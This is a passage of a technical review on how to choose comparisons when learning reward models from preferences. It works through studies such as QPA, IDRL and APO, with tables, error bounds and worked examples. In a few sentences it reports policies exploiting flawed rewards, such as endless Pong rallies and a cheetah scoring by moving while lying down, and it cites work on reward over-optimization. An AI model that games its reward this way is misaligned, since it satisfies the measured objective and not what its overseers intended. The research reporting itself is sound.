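The policy result is weaker evidence than the reward-model result. It comes from five seeds instead of 12, and Zhou and Biyik ran significance tests only on the log-likelihoods, so they could have missed a modest difference between the policies. Active selection also produced no clear reward-model gain for dropout and PreferenceEKF, so the test of whether such gains improve the policy depends mostly on the deep ensemble.

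### Why the policies might have come out equal

The choice of tasks probably explains part of this, since a policy can do well on some D4RL datasets with almost any reward. Zhou and Biyik knew about this problem and also trained policies on the true reward and on zero reward. On most tasks these policies marked the upper and lower limits of performance, so the reward usually made some difference. They don't say on how many tasks the difference was large.

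The pen tasks look the least informative. Their data come from a human operator and an expert-level policy, so copying the recordings should work fairly well. The runners' datasets vary in quality, and the reward probably matters on only some of them. In the mazes, a policy needs the reward to learn where to go, so insensitivity to the reward is a poor explanation for a tie there. But the average over all tasks might not reveal a difference in the mazes. Zhou and Biyik say they averaged the return. If they didn't rescale it, a runner with a return of 4,000 counts about 30 times as much as a maze policy with a return of 130.

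Sixty-eight labels may also have been enough for a good reward model, however they were chosen. The policies performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, so better labels could have improved them only slightly. The dataset mixes mediocre and expert running, so most comparisons between the two should be easy, and a reward model could learn the main distinction from few labels. Even in Shin and colleagues' medium maze, 15 randomly chosen labels took the policy 72% of the way from random behaviour to the level reached with the true reward.

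If so, active selection might still have produced better policies at 10 or 20 labels. The area includes those budgets, but the policy test seems to have used only the reward models from the end of the run. Active selection can change the area without changing the final reward model much, as in the invented example at 300 labels.

Dropout is harder to explain this way. In an experiment on how the methods scale, its final log-likelihood with 100 sampled models was −0.72, below the −0.69 of a model that gives every label a probability of 0.5. A reward model that was really less informative than a coin toss shouldn't train a competitive policy on a task where the reward matters.

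But overconfidence can make log-likelihood that low even when the ordering is good. The two reward models that scored −0.33 and −0.69, for example, were both 90% accurate. That difference in log-likelihood, none of which comes from better ordering, is about three times the deep ensemble's gain from active selection.

Such a difference would hardly affect IQL. Zhou and Biyik normalized the rewards before training the policies, so making every reward three times as large would have no effect. Averaging the sampled models also hides how much their predictions differ. Active selection by information gain is meant to reduce those differences, which can improve the predicted probabilities without changing the average reward much.

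The calibration results give some support to this explanation. On one runner dataset, PreferenceEKF's confidence matched its accuracy most closely, but the active deep ensemble had the best Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities. A method with worse calibration can have a better Brier score only if it is better at telling which clip is preferred. So the ensemble probably ranked the clips in each pair at least as well as PreferenceEKF, although its log-likelihood was lower over the 12 tasks. This evidence comes from one task with three seeds.

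Zhou and Biyik report log-likelihood and calibration for these reward models but not held-out accuracy, which would help explain why the active ensemble's gain of 0.12 left the policies equal. If the active and random ensembles ordered the test pairs equally well, the gain was in confidence. If the active ensemble ordered them better, the policies must have been equal because of the tasks, because the rewards were already good enough, or because of policy training. Overconfidence seems the best explanation for dropout's good policies, but it is still unclear why the ensemble's gain had no effect.

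Zhou and Biyik describe the lack of a consistent correlation between reward-model scores and policy performance as a known pattern in both robot control and language models, citing Gao and colleagues' work on over-optimization among their examples. They say that PreferenceEKF can produce reward models good enough to train competitive policies, but explicitly don't claim that it leads to better policies. They aimed to learn a reward model from fewer labels, and they leave its effect on policy training to later work.

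## Choosing queries that matter to the policy

Zhou and Biyik trained their policies on recordings completed before labelling began. When a policy instead trains while people label its behaviour, it keeps changing, so a label may concern behaviour it no longer produces. This may be why informative labels don't always improve the policy, and it suggests choosing comparisons for their expected benefit to the policy instead of to the reward model. Interest in this idea grew out of some disappointing early results.

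### Early comparisons with random selection

Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed and kept the pairs on which an ensemble of three reward models disagreed most. They then repeated the training with randomly selected pairs and compared the true returns. The robot tasks used 700 program-generated labels and five runs each, and the Atari games used 5,500 labels and three runs each. They report the results only as learning curves, and they judged that selecting by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. They called the method a crude approximation and would have preferred to select queries by the expected value of the information in a label.

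In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", the timing of the labels mattered. When all the labels were collected at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tried the same kind of disagreement estimate in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* and found it no better than random selection. It also slowed the reward model's updates, so they used random selection in their experiments. They give no figures for the comparison.

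*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports a more favourable result from comparing selection methods on a simulated four-legged robot, with up to 2,000 labels and ten runs per method. Selecting queries by ensemble disagreement or by the entropy of a single reward model's prediction led to higher returns than random selection, but picking clips to be as different from one another as possible did not. One of the simulated annotators could call two clips equally good. Disagreement and entropy produced more of these ties than the other methods and still led to better policies, so near-ties aren't always wasted labels. But Lee and colleagues conclude that the effect of such design choices varies with the task.

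Later results are similarly mixed. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that selection by disagreement helped on some robot-arm tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference on others. In *LEMUR* (2026), selection by entropy gave a modest gain over random selection, but the amount of behaviour shown in each comparison mattered more. Christiano and colleagues had also found longer clips more useful per comparison but less useful per frame.

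### Labels about behaviour the policy has left behind

*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for the weak results. It argues that selection methods often pick clips unlike anything the current policy does. Labeling such a clip may improve the reward model, but not for the behavior the policy is currently learning.

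Their experiments build on PEBBLE, the algorithm that Lee and colleagues used for the four-legged robot. PEBBLE is off-policy, meaning that it keeps learning from stored experience, which saves a lot of simulation. Before any labelling, it spends some time visiting as many different states as it can. The clips for annotators also come from stored experience, so many show what earlier versions of the policy did.

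A small navigation test shows the problem. An agent on a square has to get from the point (1, 1) to (10, 10), moving at most 1 unit in each coordinate per step. A program compares clips of five steps, using the negative distance to the goal as the true reward. There are only eight labels, requested one at a time, and the first is random in every run. Hu and colleagues chose the other seven in one of three ways:

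- at random from the stored experience;
- by ensemble disagreement, also from the stored experience;
- from the most recent experience only, which they call policy-aligned selection.

Suppose the agent already heads roughly towards the goal, and the first few labels are for comparisons between clips along that route. The reward models were all fitted to those labels, so they mostly give similar predictions for similar clips. A clip of the agent's early wandering in a distant corner of the square is unlike any labelled clip, so the models' predictions for it differ and it gets a high disagreement score. Labelling it would provide information about the reward in that corner, but the agent no longer goes there.

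Hu and colleagues plotted the third to fifth selected pairs and found that random and disagreement-based selection mostly picked clips from outside the region the policy was visiting. Policy-aligned selection picked clips from inside that region, and the policy learned faster.

For the larger tasks, PEBBLE selects clips from a buffer of 100 trajectories, which Hu and colleagues shrink to the latest ten in most tasks. Two clips drawn at random from 100 equally long trajectories have only a 1% chance of both coming from the latest ten.

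Policy-aligned selection picks comparisons at random from a smaller pool, without an acquisition function. Its success is therefore evidence that choosing the right pool helps, but it doesn't show that estimating the usefulness of each comparison does.

### An error bound

Hu and colleagues also argue mathematically for concentrating on the current policy's behaviour. Their argument uses the Q-function, $Q_r(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. A reward $t$ steps ahead is weighted by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1.

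Let $r$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the learned one, and $\hat Q$ the algorithm's estimate of $Q_{\hat r}$. Write $\|\cdot\|$ for the average absolute size of a quantity over the states and actions that the policy visits. Suppose that

$$\|\hat r-r\| \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|Q_{\hat r}-\hat Q\| \le \alpha.$$

So $\varepsilon$ limits the reward model's error and $\alpha$ limits the error from estimating the Q-function. The total error in the value estimates is at most the sum of two parts:

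$$\|Q_r-\hat Q\| \le \|Q_r-Q_{\hat r}\| + \|Q_{\hat r}-\hat Q\| \le \|Q_r-Q_{\hat r}\| + \alpha.$$

A Q-function equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times its expected value at the next step. The difference between $Q_r$ and $Q_{\hat r}$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ on average now, plus $\gamma$ times the difference one step later. Repeating this for every later step gives $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots$, and so

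$$\|Q_r-\hat Q\| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the experiments, an average reward error of 0.01 can cause a value error of up to $1 + \alpha$. The bound doesn't depend on the reward model's errors on behaviour that the policy never produces.

The main weakness is that the bound covers only how accurately the algorithm evaluates the current policy. Improving the policy requires judging actions that it rarely or never takes, and a reward model can be completely wrong about those even when $\varepsilon = 0$.

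The proof also assumes that the average over visited states stays the same when every state moves one step ahead. This holds for the long-run behaviour of a policy that never stops, but not generally for episodes that start from a fixed state. The bound can also be large when the reward error is harmless. Adding 1 to every reward raises $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ from 0 to 100, yet the best policy stays the same if all episodes have equal length. Hu and colleagues present the bound as intuition, not as a tight guarantee, and it can't be used to calculate how many on-policy labels would bring $\varepsilon$ down to a given level.

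### The selection change and the full method

The most controlled test changes only how PEBBLE selects comparisons. On three locomotion tasks (a two-legged walker walking, the same walker running, and a cheetah running), Hu and colleagues calculated how probable the selected clips were under the current policy. Policy-aligned clips were much more probable than the clips PEBBLE chose by disagreement, which had low probability. Policy-aligned selection also improved returns considerably. The paper again reports these results as curves, without summary numbers.

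Even this test changes both the pool and the selection method, because PEBBLE applies disagreement to a large pool and policy-aligned selection draws at random from a small one. Applying disagreement to the latest ten trajectories would show whether an acquisition function improves on random selection within a policy-aligned pool.

The full method, QPA (query-policy alignment), also uses hybrid experience replay, which draws half of the Q-function's training experience from the latest trajectories. It adds data augmentation, which turns each labelled pair into 20 pairs of shorter clips with the same label. The next table compares QPA with PEBBLE and SURF. SURF still selects by disagreement, but it adds its own data augmentation and also trains on pairs labelled by the reward model. The first eight rows show true returns and the last three show success rates, all averaged over five runs.

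| Task | Labels | True reward | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, walking | 60 | 949 | 205 | 544 | 672 |
| Walker, walking | 100 | 949 | 389 | 611 | 803 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 949 | 571 | 830 | 862 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 832 | 234 | 400 | 468 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 812 | 521 | 462 | 653 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 925 | 491 | 458 | 670 |
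| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 660 | 410 | 431 | 496 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 503 | 385 | 333 | 467 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 100% | 74% | 51% | 80% |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 92% | 58% | 47% | 65% |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 100% | 80% | 50% | 84% |

QPA beats PEBBLE in every row. On the walking task with 100 labels, it more than doubles the return, from 389 to 803, but not all of that gain comes from better selection. SURF reaches 611 on the same task while selecting by disagreement, so making better use of the same number of labels can produce a large gain by itself. When Hu and colleagues added QPA's parts to PEBBLE one at a time, policy-aligned selection helped, but the method also needed hybrid replay to work properly. Replay alone gave a slight improvement on some tasks.

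Results also varied a lot between runs, which the table does not show. At 100 labels, QPA's lead over PEBBLE in walking is more than four times its approximate standard error. On the three robot-arm tasks, the leads are only 5 to 7 percentage points, with standard errors of roughly 19 to 27 points. The lead of 179 on the four-legged walking task is also smaller than its standard error. So the evidence for QPA is good for the walker but quite weak for the robot arm.

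Hu and colleagues repeated the cheetah test with 100 labels from two people, and QPA again learned more efficiently than PEBBLE. The human labels also exposed a flaw in the true reward, which counts only forward speed. The program labeled a cheetah that was lying down but still moving forward as better than one standing still, which people generally wouldn't do. Policies trained on the human labels moved more naturally, an improvement that the true return doesn't measure.

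### Was the reward model more accurate overall?

According to Hu and colleagues, selecting queries by disagreement may improve the reward model over the full range of behaviour while doing little for the policy. If so, active selection would do better only on accuracy. But they inferred this after showing that the selected clips were unlike the policy's current behaviour and that the policy did worse. They never measured the reward models' accuracy on a broad set of held-out comparisons. Policy-aligned labels might have produced a more accurate reward model everywhere. Testing both reward models on clips from the whole buffer, as well as on an on-policy test set, would settle whether they did.

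The explanation also fits some of the earlier results poorly. Hu and colleagues cite the finding by Ibarz and colleagues as an example of the puzzle, but apart from an initial batch, the clips in that study came from the latest round of training. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy algorithms, which Hu and colleagues say don't have the problem. Yet selecting by disagreement gave little or no benefit in the first study and did harm on some tasks in the second. Lee and colleagues found that disagreement beat random selection with PEBBLE, even though old clips are common there. Misalignment is probably a real problem for off-policy training, but something else must also limit selection by disagreement. One possible limit is that three reward models give only a rough estimate of uncertainty.

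### Better behaviour that the policy hasn't found

One objection to policy-aligned selection is that people can't guide the policy towards something better if they only see what it already does. In an extreme case from the Atari experiments, Ibarz and colleagues' policies made no progress from preferences alone in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are hard to find by chance. They improved only after the researchers added recordings of an expert playing. If every clip shows equally unsuccessful play, choosing among the clips won't help much.

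Hu and colleagues tested a version of the objection by taking 20% or 50% of the comparisons from the entire replay buffer instead of the latest trajectories. This made the policies worse on locomotion tasks. They argue that old experience contains high-reward behaviour only by chance, so searching it wastes labels. They expect new behaviour to come from the reinforcement-learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), which gives the policy a bonus for varying its actions. New behaviour then appears in the latest trajectories, where annotators can judge it. Removing the bonus did make QPA perform worse.

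This reply is convincing for old clips, but it doesn't cover clips generated specifically to show the policy an alternative. Most of the buffer comes from earlier, less trained policies, so it is unlikely to contain better behaviour. The locomotion tasks are also easier because a slightly faster or more upright robot earns more reward, so the policy can improve in small steps. A harder test would be a task with two quite different solutions, where the policy has settled on the worse one.

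Even policy-aligned selection needs some variety. Hu and colleagues found that shrinking the buffer below ten trajectories didn't always help, perhaps because the clips became too similar for a comparison to be informative. A buffer of 50 was too large for the running four-legged robot, but they used 30 or 60 for the robot arm, so the right size seems to depend on the task.

A more direct approach is to make the policy seek out behaviour that might be better. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with ensembles that predict the reward, the effects of actions and the value of what comes later. A planner favours both behaviour with a high predicted return and behaviour on which the ensembles disagree. On a set of robot-arm tasks, this method needed substantially less experience than model-free preference learning or planning without the uncertainty bonus. The result supports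 directed exploration in general, but it isn't a test of selecting comparisons, because the method changes what the robot does as well as which clips people label.

### Asking which policy would be better

Another approach is to consider several policies that might be the best and ask only questions that help distinguish between them. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) introduces a version called IDRL.

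In one example, a robot collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. There are four items, a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and the robot has only four moves. Given the layout, only two routes could be optimal. Both include the cherry and skip the pear, so the robot needs to know only how the person rates the apple and the corn. It can solve the task with two questions, whereas learning the whole reward function takes four.

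The general procedure has four steps:

1. Draw several plausible reward functions from the current beliefs about the reward, and train a policy for each. These are the candidates for the best policy.
2. Find the two candidates, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Choose the question whose answer should give the most information about that difference.
4. Update the beliefs with the answer and start again. When the budget runs out, train the final policy on the average of the plausible rewards.

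In symbols, if $G(\pi)$ is the return of a policy, the third step picks the question $q$, with unknown answer $y$, that maximises

$$I\big(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\, y \mid q\big).$$

Ordinary information gain has the reward model's parameters in place of the return difference.

When the beliefs about the reward are Gaussian, the calculation is simple. Let $v$ be the vector of differences between how often $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ visit each state, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the beliefs about the rewards. The variance of the return difference is then

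$$\operatorname{Var}\big[G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2)\big] = v^{\top}\Sigma v,$$

and the best question is the one that leaves this variance smallest. States that both policies visit equally often have a zero in $v$ and drop out.

Suppose, in the food example, that one route includes the apple and the other the corn. Let the beliefs about the four ratings be independent, with a variance of 4 for the cherry and 1 for everything else. The return difference starts with a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. If the person gives exact ratings, the possible first questions have these effects:

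| Item to rate | Variance of its rating before the answer | Variance of the return difference after the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cherry | 4 | 2 |
| Pear | 1 | 2 |
| Apple | 1 | 1 |
| Corn | 1 | 1 |

A method that queries the most uncertain reward would choose the cherry, which can't affect the choice of route, whereas IDRL queries the apple or the corn.

IDRL selects queries using the difference in return between policies, rather than maximising information about which policy is best. One reason is that tracking probabilities for all possible policies is infeasible. Another is that knowing which policy is best hardly matters when two are almost equally good. Using the difference in return, IDRL focuses its queries on cases where choosing the wrong policy could greatly reduce return.

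### Reward error beside policy regret

Lindner and colleagues evaluated the reward model by the cosine similarity between the learned and true reward weights, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction, and the policy by its regret. Measuring both makes their study more useful here than one that reports only returns.

In one set of experiments, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A program rated individual clips numerically, so these were not preference labels. After 20 ratings, the policies had the following regrets (lower is better):

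| Selection method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

(Expected improvement looks for clips likely to receive a higher rating than any so far.)

For the swimming robot, IDRL reached its much lower regret without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall. Its queries first covered clips near the starting position, then moved further along the corridor as the policy improved. The other methods' queries covered the whole corridor throughout. This result comes close to the outcome in which active selection improves policy quality but not reward-model accuracy.

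The advantage was smaller in a driving simulation where the method compared whole trajectories. IDRL had the lowest regret, but its regret was only slightly below that of ordinary information gain. Lindner and colleagues attribute the small difference to the simplicity of the environment.

A neural-network version of IDRL learned from 1,400 simulated comparisons on eight standard robot tasks, with five runs per task. On average, it produced good policies faster than random selection or information gain, but results varied by task. It was clearly better on Hopper, about equal on a two-legged walker, and worse than random selection on a few tasks, including HalfCheetah.

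Part of the average gain came from a larger choice of comparisons. IDRL could use clips from its three candidate policies as well as the main one, while the other methods could use only the main policy's clips. When Lindner and colleagues ran IDRL without the extra clips, it usually did worse, although it did better on one swimming task. The extra clips also partly answer the objection about narrow queries, because each candidate policy is trained to maximise some plausible reward and can show annotators behaviour that the main policy would never produce.

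With neural networks, IDRL took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 20 for the simpler methods. In the corridor tasks, it took about 40 hours, compared with two or three. Updating the candidates only once cut this to between 10 and 20 hours, but IDRL then lost much of its advantage. Whether the extra computing time is worthwhile depends on how expensive the labels are.

IDRL also aims to find a good policy for a single environment. If the floor plan in the food example changed so that a route could include the pear, the robot would have to start asking questions again. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward model for reuse in other environments. For that purpose, accuracy on a wider range of behaviour is a reasonable goal.

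### Rewards that lead to the same behaviour

A selection method can also ignore differences between reward functions that don't affect behaviour, without training any candidate policies. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) lets researchers choose a function $f(\theta,\theta')$ that measures how similar two reward models are for their purpose. The method then picks the comparison that should leave the plausible models most similar to each other under $f$.

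For a comparison $c$ with possible labels $\ell$, the score is

$$\sum_{\ell} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\theta'}\big[P(\ell \mid c,\theta)\,P(\ell \mid c,\theta')\,f(\theta,\theta')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[P(\ell \mid c,\theta)\big]}.$$

The two probabilities in the numerator give more weight to pairs of models that both assign the label a high probability. The method needs only one set of samples from the current beliefs, because it reweights those samples for each possible label instead of fitting new models.

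If only length matters for the task in the example with long answers and emoji, we can set $f$ to 1 when two of the four reward models have the same preference about length and to 0 otherwise. Before any comparison is labeled, two randomly drawn models agree about length half the time. Labeling a comparison of a long answer with a short one raises the expected agreement to $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.905$. Labeling a comparison about emoji leaves it at 0.5, although ordinary information gain rated the two comparisons equally.

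Ellis and colleagues tried three measures of similarity between reward models. The first compares the preferences that two models predict, and the second compares the probabilities they give to a set of trajectories. The third, called EPIC distance, ignores certain changes to a reward function that leave the optimal policy the same.

In every experiment, the comparisons came from one setting and the tests from another:

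- Artificial trajectories had 15 features, and the distribution of ten of them changed between the two settings.
- A robot arm learned where to place a spoon when feeding a patient, and the reward then had to work for a different model of arm.
- A reward for writing quality came from comments in a Reddit forum about veterinary questions, and the tests used a philosophy forum.

Simulated annotators chose the answer with the higher true reward about 95% of the time. The new methods beat information gain in all three settings, over 50 or 100 runs, but they had the advantage of using examples from the target setting, which information gain couldn't use. In the Reddit test, the method designed to predict preferences eventually did better on the trajectory measure than the method designed for that measure. Ellis and colleagues suspect this happened because their rule chooses one comparison at a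 time and doesn't plan ahead.

Ellis and colleagues aim at behaviour, but they didn't train any policies. They point out that comparing reward functions directly keeps failures in policy training out of the results. However, it also leaves open whether the improved reward functions would have trained better policies. The experiments didn't include random selection, the usual baseline, so they show an improvement over information gain but not that either method needs fewer labels than random selection.

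## Language-model studies in which both measures favoured active selection

Liu and colleagues describe active selection as a way to make the reward model more accurate with a limited number of labels. Several language-model studies have found that it does this and also improves the generated text. Most of them evaluated text chosen by best-of-N sampling from a fixed policy, but Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, 2024) compared the accuracy of reward models and then trained policies with them.

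### A quarter of the labels and a better policy

Their method, APO, represents each response by features taken from a language model. If $d$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair, the pair scores

$$\sqrt{d^\top V^{-1} d}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s d_s d_s^\top,$$

where the sum runs over the pairs selected so far and $\lambda$ is a small constant. A pair scores highly if its responses differ in a way that few of the selected pairs have covered.

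In the first experiment, the small language model GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier labelled a pool of 5,000 pairs, and another 2,000 pairs served as the test set. A reward model trained on 250 labels (5% of the pool) chosen by APO was more accurate than one trained on 2,000 labels (40%) chosen at random.

Das and colleagues then trained two policies with PPO. One used a reward model trained on 500 labels selected by APO. The other used the most accurate reward model that random selection had produced, which was trained on 2,000 labels. The first policy won 60% of the comparisons between them, even though its reward model had a quarter as many labels.

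The task was also unusually easy, because the reward model had to learn only one quality and the classifier that labelled the pairs also judged the policies. Das and colleagues give a single win rate and don't say how much it varies between training runs.

The second experiment used Anthropic's dialogue data and the language model Gemma 2B. The researchers used a larger reward model to measure the gap between the two responses in each pair, then used these gaps to build a pool of 8,000 pairs. Close pairs made up 56% of the pool, compared with about 43% of the source data. The researchers chose this mix to show why careful selection matters, so random selection probably did worse than it would have on the original mix.

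APO again gave the more accurate reward model. With 2,000 labels each, its policy beat the one from random selection by 60% to 40% on 2,000 test prompts. The choice of test prompts adds an uncertainty of only about one percentage point to those figures, but again there is no estimate of the variation between training runs.

### The theorem about random selection

Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts at random can leave the policy with a large error. They measure the policy $\pi_T$ that results from $T$ labels by its suboptimality gap,

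$$R(T) = \max_{x}\,\max_{y}\,\big[r_G(x,y) - r_G(x,\pi_T(x))\big],$$

which is the true reward lost on the prompt where the policy does worst.

Their proof uses $N$ prompts with two responses each. On all but one prompt, the better response's feature vector minus the worse one's is $(1, 0)$. On the remaining prompt, the difference is $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true reward weights are $\alpha(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, so the better response's reward is higher by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

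With $N = 10{,}000$ prompts and $T = 100$ labels, random selection will probably never pick the unusual prompt. The labels then show only that the first feature is good, so the best-fitting weights of the permitted size are $(\alpha, 0)$. These weights rank the responses correctly on the 9,999 ordinary prompts but put the worse response ahead by $\alpha/2$ on the unusual one. The proof sets $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$. With that value, this error occurs with a probability of at least $1 - 2T/N$, or 98%, and lowers the reward on that prompt by 9.2 units.

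With $\lambda = 1$ and one ordinary prompt already labelled, the squared score is 0.5 for the other ordinary prompts and 0.875 for the unusual one, so APO would select the unusual prompt next. If both labels are correct, the best-fitting weights equal the true weights.

The theorem has little bearing on average performance. In the example, random selection produces a reward model that is 99.99% accurate, and the average loss over all prompts is below 0.001. Missing the rare prompt matters only if that prompt is important, for instance because a bad answer would be dangerous. Random selection also becomes less likely to miss it as the number of labels grows, with only a 5% chance at 30,000 labels.

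Das and colleagues prove an upper bound on APO's gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. But the bound also contains a factor $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is large if some labels are almost certain in advance. In the example $\kappa$ is about 100 million, which makes the bound far larger than the 9.2 units that random selection loses. So the two theorems don't prove that APO does better than random selection on this example, although the direct calculation shows that it does.

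### Better rankings and better picks

Shen and colleagues measured both the reward model's ranking of responses and its best-of-500 picks, but didn't train a policy. The D-optimal rule that did best in their tests is close to APO, with one addition. It multiplies each pair's contribution by the variance of the label:

$$\mathcal I = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^\top.$$

This is the Fisher information about the reward model's final-layer weights, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the first response wins. The goal is to find the batch with the largest determinant of $\mathcal I$.

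Suppose that the current reward weights are 0 and 0.7, and that the batch already contains a pair with feature difference $(2, 0)$. Here are four candidates for the second place:

| Feature difference | Predicted probability | Determinant for the batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 0) | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0, 0.2) | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| (0, 10) | 0.999 | 0.09 |
| (0, 2) | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The first candidate repeats what the batch already covers, the second compares two nearly identical responses, and the third has a predictable label. Selecting by predictive entropy would pick the first, because its label is about equally likely to go either way.

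The training data had 40,000 prompts with ten responses each. In every round, the researchers drew 500 prompts, which gave 22,500 possible pairs. Each method then selected 125 to 1,000 pairs from a random 20,000 of these, and an existing reward model labelled them. D-optimality remained the best method across two datasets and three language models, with five seeds each, and its results varied less than those of the other methods. It also improved with smaller batches and more frequent retraining.

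Not every active method had such an advantage. In a two-dimensional toy problem, entropy sampling chose much the same comparisons as random selection. Shen and colleagues report the language-model results as curves and do not state how many labels each method saved.

The agreement between their two measures is also weaker evidence than it appears, because both depend on how the reward model ranks the same 500 responses, and the model that supplied the labels grades both. A better ranking would usually put a better response at the top, so the two measures would usually improve together.

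Zhao and Jun used more independent tests. They trained a linear reward model on fixed features from a 2-billion-parameter language model, adding 50 labels at a time. Their rule scores each pair by the uncertainty about its reward gap minus the gap's estimated size. In the accuracy test, which used people's labels, the rule beat random selection and four active methods. D-optimality did well early but then improved little, while picking the pairs with the smallest predicted gap started slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun's rule combines these two ideas and did well throughout.

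The best-of-8 test compared the paper's method with the same five alternatives at three label budgets, using two judges. The method did better in all 30 comparisons, although some confidence intervals included zero. The 30 results aren't independent, because they all use the same 1,000 prompts and the same eight responses to each. The 50 runs vary the training data but reuse these responses.

### The relative-improvement formula

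Zhao and Jun report the best-of-8 results as

$$100 \times \frac{\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r_{\text{old}}}{\bar r_{\text{old}} - \bar r_{\text{pick}}}.$$

Here $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{old}}$ are the judge's average scores for the responses picked with their method and with the competing one. The third average, $\bar r_{\text{pick}}$, is for a response picked at random from the eight, with no reward model at all. (Random selection of labels is one of the competing methods and has its own $\bar r_{\text{old}}$.)

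The division has a good purpose. Two judges may score on different scales, and multiplying all of a judge's scores by ten leaves the percentage unchanged. But a small lead still becomes a large percentage when the competing method gained little. In these invented cases, a random pick always scores 1.00 and the new method always leads by 0.01:

| Competing method | New method | Relative improvement |
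| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.40 | 1.41 | 2.5% |
| 1.05 | 1.06 | 20% |
| 1.01 | 1.02 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | −100% |

In the last row, the competing method does worse than a random pick, so the formula turns an improvement into a negative number.

The formula also exaggerates the differences between competing methods. If the new method scores 1.10, its relative improvement is 25% over a method that scores 1.08 and 150% over one that scores 1.04, so a lead three times as large gives a percentage six times as large. Zhao and Jun found the largest percentages against selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first that is uncertain enough, and smaller ones against D-optimality. The percentages probably rank these two methods correctly, but alone they don't show how much better the responses were.

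### Labels for the best responses

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) report a much larger saving, also without training a policy. Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each randomly chosen prompt, and the selection method picked two for labelling. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the annotators. To test the learned reward model, they had it pick the best of 100 new Nano responses to each of 2,048 prompts, and the simulated annotator compared each pick with an ordinary Nano response.

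The best method was double Thompson sampling. It draws a reward model at random from an ensemble of ten and selects the response that model scores highest, then does the same for a second response. If the two responses are the same, it repeats the second draw. It needed only about a tenth as many labels to reach the win rate that random selection had at 30,000.

Infomax, which picks the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the ensemble, did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information that didn't help to find good responses. Suppose every model in the ensemble rates responses A and B above C and D. Half the models give A a 0.6 chance of beating B and the other half 0.4, a variance of 0.01. For C against D, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, a variance of 0.16. Double Thompson sampling would pick A and B,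 but infomax would pick C and D, even though best-of-N would never return either.

Random selection has a similar weakness, since only 2% of random pairs from 100 responses include the best one and fewer than 1% have both responses in the top ten. Some of the saving therefore comes from asking about good responses. Boltzmann exploration, which favours responses with a high predicted reward and does not estimate uncertainty, was the best of the methods that used a single reward model. Double Thompson sampling did considerably better, so the uncertainty estimates helped too.

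Dwaracherla and colleagues used held-out log-likelihood to choose learning rates and to compare the ensemble with a single network, but not to compare the selection methods, so the study doesn't show that active selection made the reward model more accurate. When each was trained on 40,000 labels, the ensemble and the single network scored about the same on individual labels, but the ensemble was much better at predicting several labels jointly, which tests whether its uncertainty is realistic. Log-likelihood on individual labels would therefore have given little reason to prefer the ensemble, although the best selection method depended on it.

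### How far best-of-N stands in for training

Dwaracherla and colleagues argue that best-of-N approximates policy training without the computation that training requires or its sensitivity to settings. Increasing N has a similar effect to weakening the drift penalty, since both let the reward model shift the output further from what the policy would normally write.

The approximation has a strict limit, however, because best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as before. Take the earlier example of a kind of response that the policy writes once in 10,000 times and the reward model scores above everything else:

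| Study | N | KL divergence from the policy | Share of picks that are the rare kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and Jun | 8 | 1.2 | 0.08% |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 100 | 3.6 | 1.0% |
| Shen and colleagues | 500 | 5.2 | 4.9% |

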